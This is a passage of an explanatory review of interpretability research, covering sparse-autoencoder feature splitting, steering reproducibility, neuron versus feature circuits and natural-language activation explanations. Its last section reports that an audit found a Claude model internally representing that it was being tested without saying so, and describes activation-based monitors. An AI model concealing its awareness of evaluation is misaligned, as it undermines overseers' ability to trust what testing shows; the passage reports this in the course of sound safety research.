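Bricken's group sees splitting as less of a problem. They suggest that models store closely related features in similar directions, so a small dictionary summarizes them and a large one gives more detail. On this view, there is no need to find a single correct number of features. Splitting would also explain some features that look like mistakes. Their smallest dictionary had a feature that fired on every word-initial " P", which seems a waste of the MLP layer's capacity. Larger dictionaries replaced it with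 many features for " P" in different contexts, with different effects.

This reply works better for describing a model than for intervening on it. If a concept is represented by one feature in a small dictionary and by twenty in a large one, ablating a single feature from each will give very different estimates of the concept's importance.

### Reproducing Anthropic's features

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, January 2026) attempts to reproduce Anthropic's main results on Llama 3.1 8B, using publicly available SAEs. In the paper, a feature must pass two tests to count as representing a concept. It must activate reliably when the concept appears in the input, and manipulating it must change the concept's role in the output.

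The researchers could extract features and steer with them, as Anthropic had, but the results of steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. Some features had unusual activation patterns, as in the paper's title, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. The researchers concluded that the method produces convincing demonstrations in selected cases but isn't reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

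This tested the method rather than Anthropic's features directly, because Claude 3 Sonnet isn't publicly available. Extending the conclusion to Claude assumes that different models learn similar features. Anthropic's researchers had been more cautious than some of their headlines suggest. Bricken's group wrote that some features probably weren't fully monosemantic, and a later Anthropic study described automatic labels as hypotheses.

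That caution addresses the complaint about labels better than the complaint about steering. The later study used steering to check its labels, but if the effect of steering changes with the layer, strength and prompt, one successful demonstration doesn't confirm that a label is right.

### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons and SAE features can also be compared without explanations, by counting how many units of each are needed to account for a behaviour. Arora and colleagues, whose work on verb agreement appeared in the first section, made this comparison. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, Llama 3.1 8B should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". The researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of units that preserves this difference when every other unit is fixed at its average activation.

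They judged each circuit by two measures. Let $m(C)$ be the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verbs when only the units in circuit $C$ behave normally. Let $m(M)$ be the difference for the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the difference when all the units are fixed. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Completeness uses the same formula, but fixes the units in the circuit and leaves the others alone. If the difference is 4 for the whole model, 0 with every unit fixed, 3.6 with only the units outside the circuit fixed, and 0.2 with only the circuit fixed, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

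When the researchers chose units with integrated gradients, the usual method, circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of features. They then switched to RelP, which calculates a gradient after replacing each nonlinear step with a linear approximation that holds for the current input. RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, and neurons were about as efficient as features. The final tests used the original model, so the approximation can't have created the result.

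RelP helped neurons more than features. It slightly improved circuits made from features of MLP outputs and didn't improve those made from residual-stream features. A selection method designed for features might restore their advantage over neurons. The main test also covers only one grammatical skill, in sentences built from templates. Still, the result undermines the common argument for SAEs that circuits of neurons are impractically large.

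Another advantage of neurons is that they leave nothing out. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, features recovered 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP layer provides, but this is measured against deleting the layer altogether. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that such figures hide how much damage SAEs do to larger models. Inserting one into a language model typically made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. In the same discussion, Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on SAEs, largely agreed but added that reconstruction isn't the only thing that matters, and Neel Nanda guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their flaws.

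A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful. These 23 neurons formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital, which matched groups Anthropic had found with learned features in a different model. Rescaling five of the six groups changed the model's answer as expected. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model output the capitals of other states.

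Changing the activation of just one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions. This is strong evidence that single neurons can have interpretable roles. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand for their clear descriptions, so the groups don't show what the other 234 were doing. They acknowledge that such circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

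### The return to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's 2023 project on explaining neurons, argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. That project had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* treats each neuron as having two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

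According to the essay, many neurons look polysemantic because they gradually extend a role to related inputs. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These inputs are connected, though a list of the neuron's top examples might seem to mix unrelated things. If such cases are typical, superposition explains much less of polysemanticity than researchers have assumed.

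Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and the language-model figures preliminary. The percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. This makes them hard to compare with OpenAI's 2023 figure, which also came from a much smaller model, GPT-2.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more precise tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and describe them. Using these descriptions, a judge could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

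Random text makes this a fairly easy test. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages, and the judge mislabels 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Only about 16% of the passages the judge labels as activating will then activate the neuron.

The study's simulation test is more demanding. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and the researchers measured how much of that damage they could undo by inserting activations simulated from the neuron's description. At high activations, they achieved 73% of the maximum possible recovery. This test links the two kinds of explanation, because a description scores well only if it predicts the activations that matter to the output. Bricken and colleagues proposed the idea in 2023 but considered it too expensive, estimating that simulating 100,000 features on a single 4,096-token text would cost $12,500 to $25,000.

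*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, supports part of the case for neurons. It focuses on what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two contexts look unrelated, and the neuron's automatic description, which is based on activating text, doesn't mention John.

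A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. This does not show that each neuron has one meaning, since a neuron could add different concepts on different occasions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods did.

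*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions whether the sparsity result means that models are easy to read. It measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold because larger models have many more neurons. The share matters for deciding whether models use neurons sparsely, but the number matters more to someone trying to explain a prediction, who has more neurons to account for in the larger models.

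### From mechanisms to text

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models, whether by neurons or by features. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and describe how they interact, but now prioritizes work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

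One reason is that it has proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. Another is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to detect problems by reading their output. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Researchers also increasingly need to find out why a model misbehaved in a particular incident, and the answer often depends on what its internal activity represented at the time.

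For these purposes, Anthropic has had more success translating activations directly into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns a residual-stream vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description. The description replaces the few active features an SAE would use to represent the vector, each of which would still need a label.

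During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed that the model sometimes represented that it was being tested without saying so. The researchers had to confirm the findings with other methods because training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to interpret. The two copies could in principle learn to use wording that rebuilds the vector well but misleads a human reader. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
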